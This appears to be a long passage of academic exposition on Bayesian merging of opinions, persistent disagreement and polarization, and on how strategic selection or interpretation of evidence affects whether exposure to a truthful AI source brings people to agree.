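Beliefs can also overlap without being similar. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart note that two agents can give an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and still satisfy absolute continuity, while probabilities of 0 and 0.000001 violate it. They also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. Such a requirement would have to specify whose prior everyone else's must overlap with, and when there are enough possibilities, no single prior will work for everyone. John Earman considered the idea that agreement about what deserves zero probability helps to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that this would make overlap among scientists true by definition, which doesn't answer whether real researchers' beliefs overlap.

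### Bets that both sides are sure to win

Miller and Sanchirico use bets to connect overlap to agreement. Suppose that before each report, Ben agrees to pay Ann $9 if it favours the drug, and Ann agrees to pay Ben $11 if it does not. Ann expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1. Ben expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of $1 per bet from the other in the long run.

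The same construction works for any two agents whose forecasts keep differing by at least some fixed amount. If they give an event probabilities p and q, with p the larger, the agent with p receives (2 − p − q)/(p − q) from the other if the event happens and pays (p + q)/(p − q) if it does not. Both then expect to gain 1. Each bet settles before the next begins, and the minimum gap between p and q keeps the stakes bounded, so a law of large numbers applies. If the disagreement never ends, each agent is sure of winning on average, and so gives zero probability to the outcome the other is sure of. Absolute continuity rules this out, so agents who satisfy it must come to agree, which is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

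The converse, that merging requires absolute continuity, is almost as general. Suppose Ben gives some event a probability of zero, while Ann gives it a positive probability. No record that Ben considered possible can raise his probability above zero. Ann expects her own probability to approach one if the event is true, so she must allow some chance that hers will approach one while his stays at zero. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994, and Pomatto and colleagues prove it for any case in which the agent whose beliefs are supposed to move toward the other's gives every finite record a positive probability.

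Miller and Sanchirico conclude that assuming absolute continuity is much the same as assuming agreement. Unless someone separately explains what the condition means for behaviour, they write, it becomes "the economic and behavioral equivalent of convergence". This criticism has less force when everybody accepts the same short list of possibilities. The readers in the original drug example agreed on what share of reports to expect under each answer, so their starting beliefs overlapped enough as long as each reader gave every answer a positive prior. But Miller and Sanchirico reply that so much initial agreement "accomplishes most of the learning by itself".

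### How typical is failure?

A second paper, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1997), shows that two people whose priors are picked at random have zero probability of eventually agreeing, even by the milder standard of weak merging.

Because no uniform distribution over priors exists, the result depends on what "at random" means. Miller and Sanchirico picture a prior as an endless tree, in which each node is a finite record and each branch carries the probability of one possible next observation. To pick a prior at random is to pick all these branch probabilities at random. Their theorem covers any way of doing so that meets either of two conditions along each path through the tree:

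- The random branch probabilities do not keep piling up on particular values.
- The branch probabilities at distant nodes are nearly independent of each other, and their variance does not shrink to zero.

If two priors are picked independently this way, they are mutually singular with probability one, and each agent assigns zero probability to their forecasts merging. The same holds for one random prior and the process that generates the data.

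Miller and Sanchirico give an example for each condition. In one population, each person is certain of a coin's exact bias, and these beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the real bias is one-quarter, the chance of picking someone who believes this is zero. In another population, each person's probability at each node is either one-third or two-thirds, as if set by a separate coin flip. Two such people will disagree indefinitely at about half of the nodes they reach.

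Whether failure is typical therefore depends on the population of priors, and nobody in these two populations learns anything about the next toss from earlier ones. The theorem doesn't cover a population like the coin-watchers in the previous section, who each have a different Beta prior. Their forecasts all follow the observed share of heads, so they converge as the record grows. We can't use the theorem to predict how real people's beliefs will behave until we know which kind of population they resemble. It does refute the idea that Bayes' rule produces agreement except in a few perverse cases. Miller and Sanchirico recommend basing restrictions on beliefs on experiments on human behaviour rather than on convenient mathematical assumptions.

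### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose a coin's bias is 0.6, but an agent is certain that it is either 0.9 or 0.3. As it observes more flips, the agent becomes certain of 0.3, even though both values are wrong by 0.3.

The reason lies in the Kullback–Leibler distance, which measures how badly a hypothesis forecasts the data on average. For each outcome, one takes the logarithm of its true probability divided by its probability under the hypothesis, and then averages these logarithms using the true probabilities. For the two biases this gives

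distance of 0.3 from the truth = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.192

distance of 0.9 from the truth = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311.

A bias of 0.9 does worse because it gives tails a probability of one in ten, when four tosses in ten land tails. The log-odds of 0.3 against 0.9 rise by an average of 0.119 per toss, which is the difference between the two distances. If the agent starts at even odds and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favor of 0.3 are about 150,000 to 1.

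Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, an agent with a wrong model ends up considering only the hypotheses in a set Berk called the "asymptotic carrier". *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the theorem with this set as the hypotheses at the smallest Kullback–Leibler distance from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give conditions for the same behaviour in much larger models. Berk also showed that the agent need not settle on one hypothesis if several are equally close. In the coin case, this happens when the true bias is about 0.639. The drift is then zero, and the agent swings forever between near-certainty that the bias is 0.9 and near-certainty that it is 0.3.

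The coin case matters for the long-run exposure argument because the person in it is open to the truth in the ordinary sense. Suppose a drug works and 60 per cent of reports favour it, but a reader expects 90 per cent to favour it if it works and 30 per cent if it does not. Even if this reader starts out 99 per cent sure that the drug works, about 40 accurate, unselected reports will bring them down to even odds, and further reports from the same truthful source will make them certain that it does not. The usual premise that everyone gives the true answer some chance is therefore too weak. Everyone must give some chance to the true answer combined with a roughly correct account of the evidence it would produce.

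A thoughtful person might notice that something was wrong, because if the bias were 0.3, the chance of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses would be less than one in a billion. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses already on the list and doesn't add new ones. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that some agents who underreact to new information do better. As their reactions become very small, they come to hold the mixture of their hypotheses that is closest to the truth. In the coin case, they would hover near equal belief in 0.9 and 0.3 and forecast heads at about 0.6, which is right even though both hypotheses are wrong.

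### Agreement or maximal disagreement

Nielsen and Stewart ask what happens when two priors overlap only partly. They keep the requirement that the second agent gives a positive probability to every finite record that the first considers possible, and relax absolute continuity only for events that no finite record can settle. Any prior P then splits into two parts,

P = δ × (a part absolutely continuous with respect to Q) + (1 − δ) × (a part mutually singular with Q),

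where δ, the degree of absolute continuity, lies between 0 and 1. Their consensus-or-polarization law is that the P-agent must give probability δ to merging with the Q-agent and probability 1 − δ to the total variation distance between them rising to its maximum of 1. The P-agent cannot coherently give any chance to the distance settling at 0.6, say, or going up and down forever.

To see why, imagine that the absolutely continuous part of P is correct with probability δ, and the singular part is correct otherwise. If the absolutely continuous part is correct, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If the singular part is correct, the P-agent comes to treat as certain an event to which the Q-agent has given probability zero, and no evidence can raise that probability. In the previous section's example, one agent was sure that a coin was fair and the other was evenly split between a fair coin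 and a biased one. The first agent has a δ of 1 and the second has a δ of 0.5, so the second expects agreement or maximal disagreement with equal probability.

Maximal disagreement in this sense is much milder than political polarization. The coin-watchers' forecasts stayed at the maximum distance from the true forecast even as they became accurate about the next toss. Still, the law shows that the guarantee of agreement is fragile, because a 1 per cent chance that the other person's assumptions exclude the truth means a 1 per cent chance of disagreement that no amount of shared evidence can remove.

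### Results that help the optimist

One response to Miller and Sanchirico is to interpret absolute continuity without referring to agreement. Zaffora Blando does this using algorithmic randomness, the study of which individual sequences count as random under a given prior. Roughly, a sequence is random if it has every statistical regularity that has probability 1 under the prior and that a computer program could specify. For a fair coin, one such regularity is that half of the tosses land heads in the long run. Under another definition, a sequence is random if no computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount on it at the prior's odds.

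Zaffora Blando considers agents whose priors a computer could calculate. If every sequence that is random for one agent is also random for the other, then absolute continuity holds and their opinions merge. This is true for all the main definitions of randomness except the weakest, which does not require the long-run share of heads to be right. If no sequence is random for both agents, and they agree on which finite records are possible, their disagreement becomes maximal. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) shows that an individual sequence satisfies a certain class of statistical laws exactly when all computable priors that start close enough to an agent's prior weakly merge with it along that sequence.

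An optimist can use these results to check whether people expect the same broad regularities in the evidence. The results do not show that more people will agree, because sharing a notion of randomness is at least as demanding as absolute continuity. Ann and Ben fail this test too, because they expect different long-run shares of favourable reports.

The optimist also gets some help with uncertain evidence. A person who half remembers a chatbot's answer is not certain of what it was, and Vovk found that merging can fail without such certainty. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, extends Bayes' rule to this case. The new probability of H is

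P(H given E) × new probability of E + P(H given not-E) × new probability of not-E.

A reader with a prior of 50 per cent would move to 60 per cent after a clearly favourable drug report and to 40 per cent after a clearly unfavourable one. If the reader is only 80 per cent sure that the report was favourable, the new probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 per cent.

*Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) shows that opinions still merge when evidence is "uncertain but solid", but in general not when it is "fluid". Evidence is solid if two people who receive the same report end up equally sure of what it said, and fluid if how sure they become depends partly on what each believed before. The theorem for solid evidence needs absolute continuity and further conditions, including that nobody expects their own probabilities to rise or fall on average. *Another Approach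 to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen) extends this theorem from pairs of people to whole communities. If every member's prior is a mixture of finitely many basic priors, and these all overlap with one another, then the whole community converges together, with no member taking arbitrarily long. A community divided into a few camps can therefore reach agreement from uncertain evidence, but only if no camp has ruled out what another believes.

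### Looking for overlap in a live dispute

An assessor can ask each side what evidence would change its view, though nobody can inspect a person's probabilities for infinite histories. The question works best when it uses numbers and is asked before the evidence arrives. In the drug dispute, the assessor could ask, "If the next hundred trials split 60 to 40 in the drug's favour, how likely would you then think it was that the drug works?" The sceptic in the original example, who starts at 10 per cent, should answer 99.7 per cent. The reader who expects 90 per cent favourable reports from a working drug would answer almost zero. Someone who has ruled out the drug would answer zero whatever the split.

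It also helps to ask each side what it expects to see if it is right and if it is wrong. If the record is very improbable under every answer, as 60 heads in 100 tosses was under both biases on the agent's list, the true hypothesis is probably missing. More evidence of the same kind won't add it, but someone might by proposing a new hypothesis.

Asking only about the disputed claim can miss a deeper disagreement. Suppose, adapting an example from Nielsen and Stewart, that a sealed note predicts a coin toss. Ann is certain that the note says "tails", and Ben is certain that it says "heads". Both think there is a 50 per cent chance that the prediction is right, so a survey about the prediction would find that they agree. If the coin then lands heads, Ann will be certain that the prediction is wrong, and Ben will be certain that it is right. An assessor should therefore also ask about the assumptions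 that connect the evidence to the claim.

People's behavior is better evidence than their descriptions of themselves. If members of a camp have changed their minds after seeing evidence, they had probably not ruled out the other answer. Williams cites cases in which language models corrected conspiracy beliefs, which suggest that dogmatism is rarer than many had assumed. One could also offer both sides a series of bets like Ann and Ben's. Taking the first few bets shows only that they disagree, but if they still accept the same odds after hundreds of reports, their forecasts are not converging.

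None of these checks can establish absolute continuity, because two people's beliefs can agree on which finite records are possible and still be mutually singular. The checks can reveal that someone has ruled out an answer or has no hypothesis that fits the data. They can also reveal that favourable trials would make someone trust the drug less, because they suspect whoever paid for the trials. That person may give the true answer a reasonable prior and still move away from it with every accurate report.

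## Checking whether people read the evidence the same way

The second premise of the long-run exposure argument is that people agree on what evidence means. A reader who trusts a drug less after each favourable trial violates this premise. Many Americans doubt that such agreement exists in politics. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 67 per cent of respondents said that partisans disagree over basic facts mainly because they interpret the same information differently.

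### One record, two conclusions

Clara and Dan both start at 50 per cent on H, the claim that the drug works. They follow the same source, which gives a verdict on H every day, forever, and says "H" on 60 per cent of days. Neither knows whether the source leans towards the truth, which would make its verdict right on 60 per cent of days, or away from it, which would make it right on 40 per cent. Clara is 90 per cent sure that it leans towards the truth, and Dan is 90 per cent sure that it leans away.

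This record would arise if H is true and the source leans towards the truth, or if H is false and the source leans away from it. Identification requires different answers to produce different long-run data, so it fails here. Clara gave the first combination a prior of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The record eventually rules out everything except these two combinations but never distinguishes between them, so Clara's probability for H ends at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. Dan's two priors are reversed, so Dan ends at 10 per cent.

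| Verdicts heard | Clara's belief in H | Dan's belief in H | Both readers' forecast that the next verdict is "H" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 54% |
| 50 | 89% | 11% | 59.7% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 60% |

Clara and Dan agree at every stage about what the source will say next. Neither has ruled out anything that the other thinks possible, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and their forecasts merge. But they agreed about the drug at first, and the shared evidence moved them 80 points apart.

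More exposure will not help, because even an endless record only multiplies Clara's odds on H by nine and divides Dan's by nine. Six favourable drug trials would multiply the odds by more than eleven if nobody disputed what they meant. For a finite list of possibilities, Danenberg gives the general rule that in the long run a Bayesian agent keeps only those that the data cannot distinguish from the truth, and their relative probabilities are the same as at the start.

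People who see the same evidence can fail to agree if they differ over whether its source leans towards the truth, but not if they differ only over how strongly it does. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, show that two people will learn the truth and agree if both are certain that the signals lean towards it, even if one thinks the signals are right 60 per cent of the time and the other thinks 90 per cent. This guarantee disappears if each person gives some chance to every possible degree of reliability, including those below one-half. There are then always some starting beliefs from which the same evidence is certain to widen the gap between them.

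People can reasonably doubt which way evidence points. In an example from the economists' later work, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional papers. A candidate for promotion with three papers there looks strong, but two thousand would make the president doubt that the journal is so selective. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site in the country suggests a faulty instrument.

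### When the doubt is almost zero

Dan's distrust is severe, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even slight doubts can leave more than slight disagreements.

In their model, two people watch the same endless series of signals. Given the true answer, the signals are independent and have fixed frequencies, but neither person knows for certain what those frequencies are. Each has a probability density over the frequencies that each answer would produce. In the standard model that density is a spike at one value. Acemoglu and colleagues instead spread it out, so that no frequency is impossible under any answer. Both people eventually learn the actual frequency, r, and with two possible answers their beliefs settle at

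final odds on H = starting odds × (density of r if H is true) / (density of r if H is false).

The whole infinite series therefore counts as a single observation, the value of r.

Suppose Clara and Dan now both trust the source. Clara is 99 per cent sure that it is right on 60.5 to 61.5 per cent of days, and Dan is 99 per cent sure that it is right on 58.5 to 59.5 per cent. Each gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that the source is uninformative, in which case any frequency is equally likely whether or not H is true. Clara initially gives H a probability of two-thirds, and Dan gives it one-third.

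If the source says "H" on 61 per cent of days, Clara's odds on H rise by a factor of about 9,900. Dan had not expected an informative source to produce that frequency and considers it equally likely under either answer, so Dan concludes that the source is uninformative and returns to one-third. Before seeing the evidence, each was 99 per cent sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other would not.

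Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such doubts exist near every standard model, including those in which both people expect the same frequency. However small the doubts are, both people can still be almost certain that they will disagree substantially. To learn the truth, a person only has to be prepared for the frequency they expect, but the two will not agree unless the other person is prepared for it too.

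The example is contrived, since a sensible Dan would conclude that the source is slightly better than expected. The theorem shows only that some vanishing doubts have this effect. If we assume that a higher share of "H" verdicts never counts against H, lasting disagreement still has a positive probability in some cases, but the theorem no longer implies that it is nearly certain.

### Why the tails of the doubt matter

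Whether disagreement lasts depends on how people interpret a frequency far from the one they expected. Suppose Clara expects an informative source to be right 70 per cent of the time and Dan expects 60 per cent. Both start at 50 per cent on H, and the source reports "H" 70 per cent of the time. Dan expected "H" to come up 60 per cent of the time if H is true and 40 per cent if H is false, so he was off by 10 points in the first case and 30 in the second. His conclusion depends on how much less likely he thinks a 30-point miss is than a 10-point miss.

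If Dan's doubt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the larger miss is 55 times less likely. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it is about 9 million times less likely. The tails of a normal distribution are exponential, meaning they fall off very fast, so as the doubt shrinks, the evidence for H becomes overwhelming and Dan comes to agree with Clara.

Polynomial tails, such as those of the Pareto and t-distributions, fall off more slowly. If the density falls with the square of the distance, a miss three times as large is one-ninth as likely. Dan then ends at 90 per cent while Clara is nearly certain, and this difference remains however small the overall doubt becomes.

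Polynomial tails arise naturally when people are unsure how wrong they might be. For instance, a normal distribution with an unknown variance becomes a t-distribution. But the gap also depends on how far apart the expectations were. If they were 61 and 59 per cent, the same polynomial tails would leave a gap of only about one percentage point.

### Agreement in the middle

Two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before ending up far apart. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the standard model leads to agreement, small enough doubts will keep the two people's beliefs as close as one likes for as long as one likes. A few signals give only coarse information, so the finer differences between their assumptions matter later. The table covers the earlier example of readers who expected 61 and 59 per cent, in the case where "H" makes up exactly 61 per cent of verdicts.

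| Verdicts heard | Clara's belief in H | Dan's belief in H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 99.99% | 35% |

Someone who hears one verdict a day would need 27 years to hear 10,000. Tiny doubts about a source may therefore do no harm in practice, and a supporter of the long-run exposure argument can accept them. Large doubts about the source's direction are much more dangerous, since they put Clara and Dan 78 points apart within 50 verdicts.

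### What kinds of polarization are possible

Bullock warns political scientists not to treat people who move apart on the same evidence as irrational, arguing that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. Danenberg works out how far this defence extends. Polarization here means that two people start on different sides, see the same evidence and each move further towards their own side. An earlier theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff shows that this cannot happen if they are judging a single question whose answers can be ordered and they agree on how likely the evidence is under each answer. It can happen when they have to judge more than one question at once, as Clara and Dan did with the drug and the source.

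Danenberg shows that Bayesian agents can even polarize on every dimension at once. Suppose two people are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. The first assigns a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both issues, 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both, and 1/4 to each mixture. The second swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8. Both then learn that the same side is right on both issues, which rules out the mixtures. The first person's belief that liberal policies are best rises from 62.5 to 75 per cent on each issue, and the second person's falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent.

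There are limits, which depend on what the two people must diverge about:

| Beliefs that must diverge | After one piece of evidence | After endless evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each issue taken separately | Possible | Possible |
| Also joint claims, such as "conservative is right on both issues" | Possible | Impossible |
| Also claims such as "conservative is right on at least one issue" | Impossible | Impossible |

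Endless evidence is more restrictive, because in the long run Bayesian agents must move in the same direction on every fully specified possibility. Clara and Dan both doubled their probability that H is true and the source leans towards the truth, Clara from 45 to 90 per cent and Dan from 5 to 10. They also both doubled their probability that H is false and the source leans away from the truth. An assessor can therefore ask people about the claim and the source together. If the same long record makes one camp more confident of a fully specified possibility and the other less confident of it, differing priors alone cannot explain the split.

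### Trust learned from experience

Clara and Dan began with opinions about the source, but people can also form such opinions as they go. In Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's (2024) *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, each period brings a new issue, such as whether masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. People never see the right answer. They judge a source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, which may rest on logic or personal experience. If they know how accurate their reasoning is and are certain that it is unbiased, their trust settles at

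trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / accuracy of own reasoning.

Accuracy is a correlation with the truth. Bias is a correlation with the conservative position after removing any overlap with the truth, so a liberal bias is a negative number.

Weak reasoning magnifies small biases because the formula divides by the accuracy of a person's own reasoning. Suppose a conservative's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. Their trust in a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 is 0.6. Their trust in a conservative source with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 is 0.3 + 0.07/0.2 = 0.65. In the model, people eventually follow whichever source they trust most, so this person follows the conservative source even though it is half as accurate.

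If people also know which position is the conservative one, the same person comes to see the neutral source as biased towards the liberals, with a perceived bias of −0.35. They have concluded from their own reasoning that conservatives tend to be right, so a source that doesn't favour conservatives seems to them to favour liberals.

People in this model update by Bayes' rule, but everyone gives zero probability to their own bias, so their hypotheses exclude the truth. Gentzkow and colleagues show that the main results survive if people admit to a small bias. The model is partly encouraging for a truthful AI, because people whose reasoning is noisy but unbiased eventually learn how accurate every source is. Disagreement is also generally small when everyone follows the same unbiased source, even if they are biased themselves. Problems arise when partisan rivals are available. Seeing all the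 sources at once can reduce the disagreement, but it can also leave it unchanged or make it worse.

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, study people who discount evidence from anyone they disagree with. Simulated scientists choose between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. Those who favour the new treatment test it, and everyone sees all the results. Each scientist's certainty that a colleague's evidence is real is

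1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)),

where d is the distance between their beliefs, m is the strength of mistrust, and P(E) is the probability that the scientist would have given the evidence anyway. If m is 2, a scientist ignores anyone whose belief is 50 or more points away.

Evidence can widen the gap between two scientists even when it moves both in the same direction. In one example, they start out 60 and 30 per cent confident in a new treatment, and the first gets seven successes in ten trials of it. Their confidence rises to 88 and 45 per cent, so the gap grows from 30 to 43 points and the sceptic will discount the next result more heavily. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in permanent polarization, 40 per cent in agreement on the truth and 10 per cent in agreement on the wrong answer, though the exact shares depend on the settings. When mistrust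 was milder, so that everyone kept some influence on everyone else, agreement still came but typically took two or three times as long.

These scientists update by Jeffrey's rule, and their evidence is "fluid" in Huttegger's sense, so their opinions need not merge. O'Connor and Weatherall do not claim that the way these scientists discount evidence is rational, though they note that Bayes' rule could reproduce it, given suitable beliefs about when colleagues report what they do. Distrust is not always a mistake. In a related model by Holman and Bruner, scientists who could learn to ignore a biased colleague did better than those who could not.

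### Contests over interpretation

A rival can also create the distrust. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's (2019) *Using Models to Persuade*, a persuader cannot change the data but can offer an account of what they mean. The audience adopts whichever account makes the data most probable, given its prior beliefs about the question. The audience has no prior over the accounts, so this is not full Bayesian updating.

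Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. In fact, each company had the same unknown chance of success, and an investor considers every value of that chance equally likely. Under this account, the record has a probability of 1.7 per cent, and the next company has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding. The entrepreneur instead says that everything changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Under that account, the record has a probability of 8.3 per cent, and the next company has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. The investor believes the entrepreneur's false account because it fits the record five times better.

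The false account wins because the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing the results. A Bayesian investor would allow for this by giving any particular turning point a low prior. If the prior odds were 19 to 1 in favour of the true account, in which the chance is constant, the posterior odds would still favour it by 3.8 to 1.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show what limits a persuader. An account that fits the data very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising data cannot move beliefs far. The highest probability that a persuader can get an audience to give an answer is

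prior probability of the answer / probability of the data under the audience's current account.

This limit is very weak when the data are random. Even a reader who understands the trials correctly and starts at 50 per cent gives a particular sequence of ten drug reports, six of them favourable, a probability of less than one in a thousand. The formula then gives a limit far above 1, so a persuader could lead this reader to any conclusion about the drug. This assumes that the reader will consider any account, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge is unrealistic, but having the truth available as an alternative may still constrain a persuader very little.

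Competition between persuaders does not reliably help the truth either. It favours accounts that make the past seem inevitable, and these leave people close to their prior beliefs. A persuader who wants the audience to reach the right conclusion may do best with a false account that fits the past too closely, because it is harder for a rival to beat. A truthful AI cannot use this tactic. A rival may not need to wait for the data, since Aina's *Tailored Stories* studies persuaders who supply interpretations without knowing what their audience will observe. For example, someone could tell people in advance that whatever a chatbot says about vaccines is propaganda.

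### A truthful AI that one camp distrusts

People who call an AI biased often think that it would favour one side whatever the facts were. Few think, as Dan did, that it leans away from the truth on every subject. Suspecting an AI of always favouring one side is enough to make exposure almost useless. Suppose a camp starts at 50 per cent on H. It is 90 per cent sure that an AI says "H" 60 per cent of the time regardless of the truth, and gives the other 10 per cent to the AI being right 60 per cent of the time. If the AI says "H" 60 per cent of the time forever, the camp's belief in H rises only to 52.6 per cent, while its suspicion of the AI rises from 90 to 94.7 per cent.

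A record of predictions that people can check might solve this, but more verdicts on H will not. Suppose Dan's source also makes predictions about other questions, leans the same way on those, and gets 60 per cent of them right. Dan's trust then grows just as belief in the drug did for the reader who started at 10 per cent. Dan is 86.5 per cent sure that the source leans towards the truth after 50 predictions, and 99.7 per cent sure after 100. If Dan has also heard a long run of verdicts on H, Dan will be equally sure of H.

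The camp that suspects partisanship can tell an honest AI from a partisan one only by looking at cases where the facts went against the side the AI supposedly supports. When the facts favour that side, both kinds of AI are equally likely to have been right. A developer who wants to earn this camp's trust should therefore publish predictions on questions where either side could turn out to be right, and the camp should look hardest at the results that went against its opponents.

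The terms of each prediction also need to be fixed in advance. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader has more freedom when the data are ambiguous and none when the data have only one accepted interpretation. A forecast that a named agency will report inflation above 3 per cent in March leaves less to argue about than a forecast that the economy will struggle.

The camp has to trust whoever judges the results. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, people can never learn which sources to trust unless they have a yardstick they believe in. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest having neutral researchers review the evidence in a polarized field, because each side may listen to people whose beliefs are closer to its own than its opponents' are.

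An AI's popularity is a poor substitute for checking. Huang (2024), in *Learning about Informativeness*, imagines investors who each receive a private recommendation from an AI system and can see what earlier investors did. An evaluator sees only the investments. If a useless system rarely makes extreme recommendations, the investors eventually settle on one choice and copy each other, just as they would with a useful system, so the evaluator may never find out whether the system is useful. If a useless system makes extreme recommendations more often than a useful one would, investors keep breaking away from the consensus, and the evaluator does find out.

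Predictions restore identification only if the AI's record on questions people can check indicates how it behaves on questions they can't. Someone may accept that a chatbot forecasts inflation honestly and still believe that its developers slanted its answers on immigration, and more inflation forecasts can't refute that belief. Checking an AI's statements also can't show what it left out.

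## Checking who selects the evidence, and whether a truthful rival corrects it

An advocate can make people certain of something false just by choosing which true reports they see. Filtering evidence this way violates the third premise of the long-run exposure argument, and checking each statement for accuracy won't reveal the filtering. A supporter of the argument can reply that a truthful rival will supply whatever the advocate left out. Whether that works depends on how much people know about the filtering and how much evidence the rival has to show.

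### One true report a day

Suppose the drug from the earlier example works, so H is true and each small trial has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the drug. If the drug did not work, the chance would be 40 per cent. Each day an advocate against the drug receives two new trial reports and shows a reader one of them, choosing an unfavourable one if possible. Both reports favour the drug on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of days, so the reader sees an unfavourable report on the other 64 per cent. These figures and the drug-trial figures below are illustrative.

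A naive reader treats filtered evidence as a random sample. Each report moves this reader's log-odds on H by 0.405 in one direction or the other, so the drift is

0.36 × 0.405 − 0.64 × 0.405 = −0.114 a day.

After 50 typical days, a naive reader who began at 50 per cent is 99.7 per cent sure that the drug does not work. An impartial source that passed on one random report a day would have moved the same reader towards the truth, but more slowly, at 0.081 a day.

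An aware reader knows the filtering rule and allows for it. If the drug did not work, at least one of the two reports would be unfavourable on 84 per cent of days. An unfavourable report therefore multiplies the aware reader's odds on H by 0.64/0.84, or 0.76, where the naive reader would multiply them by 0.67. A favourable report multiplies them by 0.36/0.16, or 2.25, because the advocate shows one only when both reports favour the drug. The drift is

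0.64 × ln(0.64/0.84) + 0.36 × ln(0.36/0.16) = 0.118 a day,

which is towards the truth, and faster than one random report a day would take the reader there. The advocate's choice reveals something about both reports, including the hidden one.

This advantage disappears as the advocate gets more reports to choose from.

| Reports to choose from each day | Days on which the reader sees an unfavourable report | Naive reader's drift | Aware reader's drift |
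|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 64% | −0.114 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 78.4% | −0.230 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 92.2% | −0.342 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 99.4% | −0.401 | 0.019 |

With ten reports to choose from, the advocate almost always finds an unfavourable one, so showing it reveals very little. The advocate shows a favourable report only when all ten favour the drug, which happens about once in 165 days, and that report multiplies the aware reader's odds by 58. On all other days the odds fall by 0.6 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, the aware reader needs about 39 days to become 99 per cent sure of the truth when the advocate chooses from two reports, and about 247 days when it chooses from ten.

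In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study whether the highest results from a larger sample inform a reader more than the same number of random results. The answer depends on how the data are distributed. Selection always helps the reader when each result is the true value plus normally distributed noise, and always harms the reader for another class of distributions. An earlier version of the paper illustrates the trade-off with a new treatment given to the healthiest patients. Good outcomes become more common, but each one is weaker evidence that the treatment works. In the drug example, selection harms the aware reader once the advocate has six or more reports to choose from.

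### What the aware reader has to know

The aware reader knows that the advocate is slanted, but its success also depends on knowing how many reports the advocate chooses from. Suppose the reader believes there are two when there are actually three. It expects to see unfavourable reports on 64 per cent of days if the drug works and on 84 per cent if it does not. They appear on 78.4 per cent of days, which is closer to the second figure, so the reader drifts towards the false answer at 0.038 a day. If the advocate has ten reports and the reader still believes there are two, the reader drifts towards the false answer at 0.265 a day.

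The reader also can't easily work out the size of the pool from the reports. An advocate with nine reports a day shows an unfavourable one on 98.99 per cent of days if the drug works, and an advocate with five shows one on 98.98 per cent of days if it does not. A reader who couldn't rule out either case would need about two thousand years of daily reports to move the log-odds between them by one unit. Identification still holds, because enough reports would eventually distinguish the two cases, but it takes too long to be useful.

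A reader who can't calculate might instead assume that any report the advocate withholds hurts its case. Suppose everyone knows that the advocate has ten reports and may show as many as it likes. If it shows four unfavourable ones, the reader assumes that the other six favour the drug. Hiding one of the four would only make the reader count seven favourable reports, so the advocate does best to show every unfavourable report it has. The reader then knows the whole record without needing a rival to reveal it, a result economists call unravelling.

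According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), competition between interested parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. The information must also be verifiable, so that a party can withhold it but not forge it.

Unravelling fails when the advocate can show only one report a day, because it has no room for the other nine and so its silence about them reveals nothing. Hyun Song Shin and other economists have shown that full disclosure can also break down when readers are unsure whether a source has any private information to withhold. Both problems arise when someone asks a chatbot about a drug. The answer has to be short, and the user doesn't know how many other true statements the chatbot could have made.

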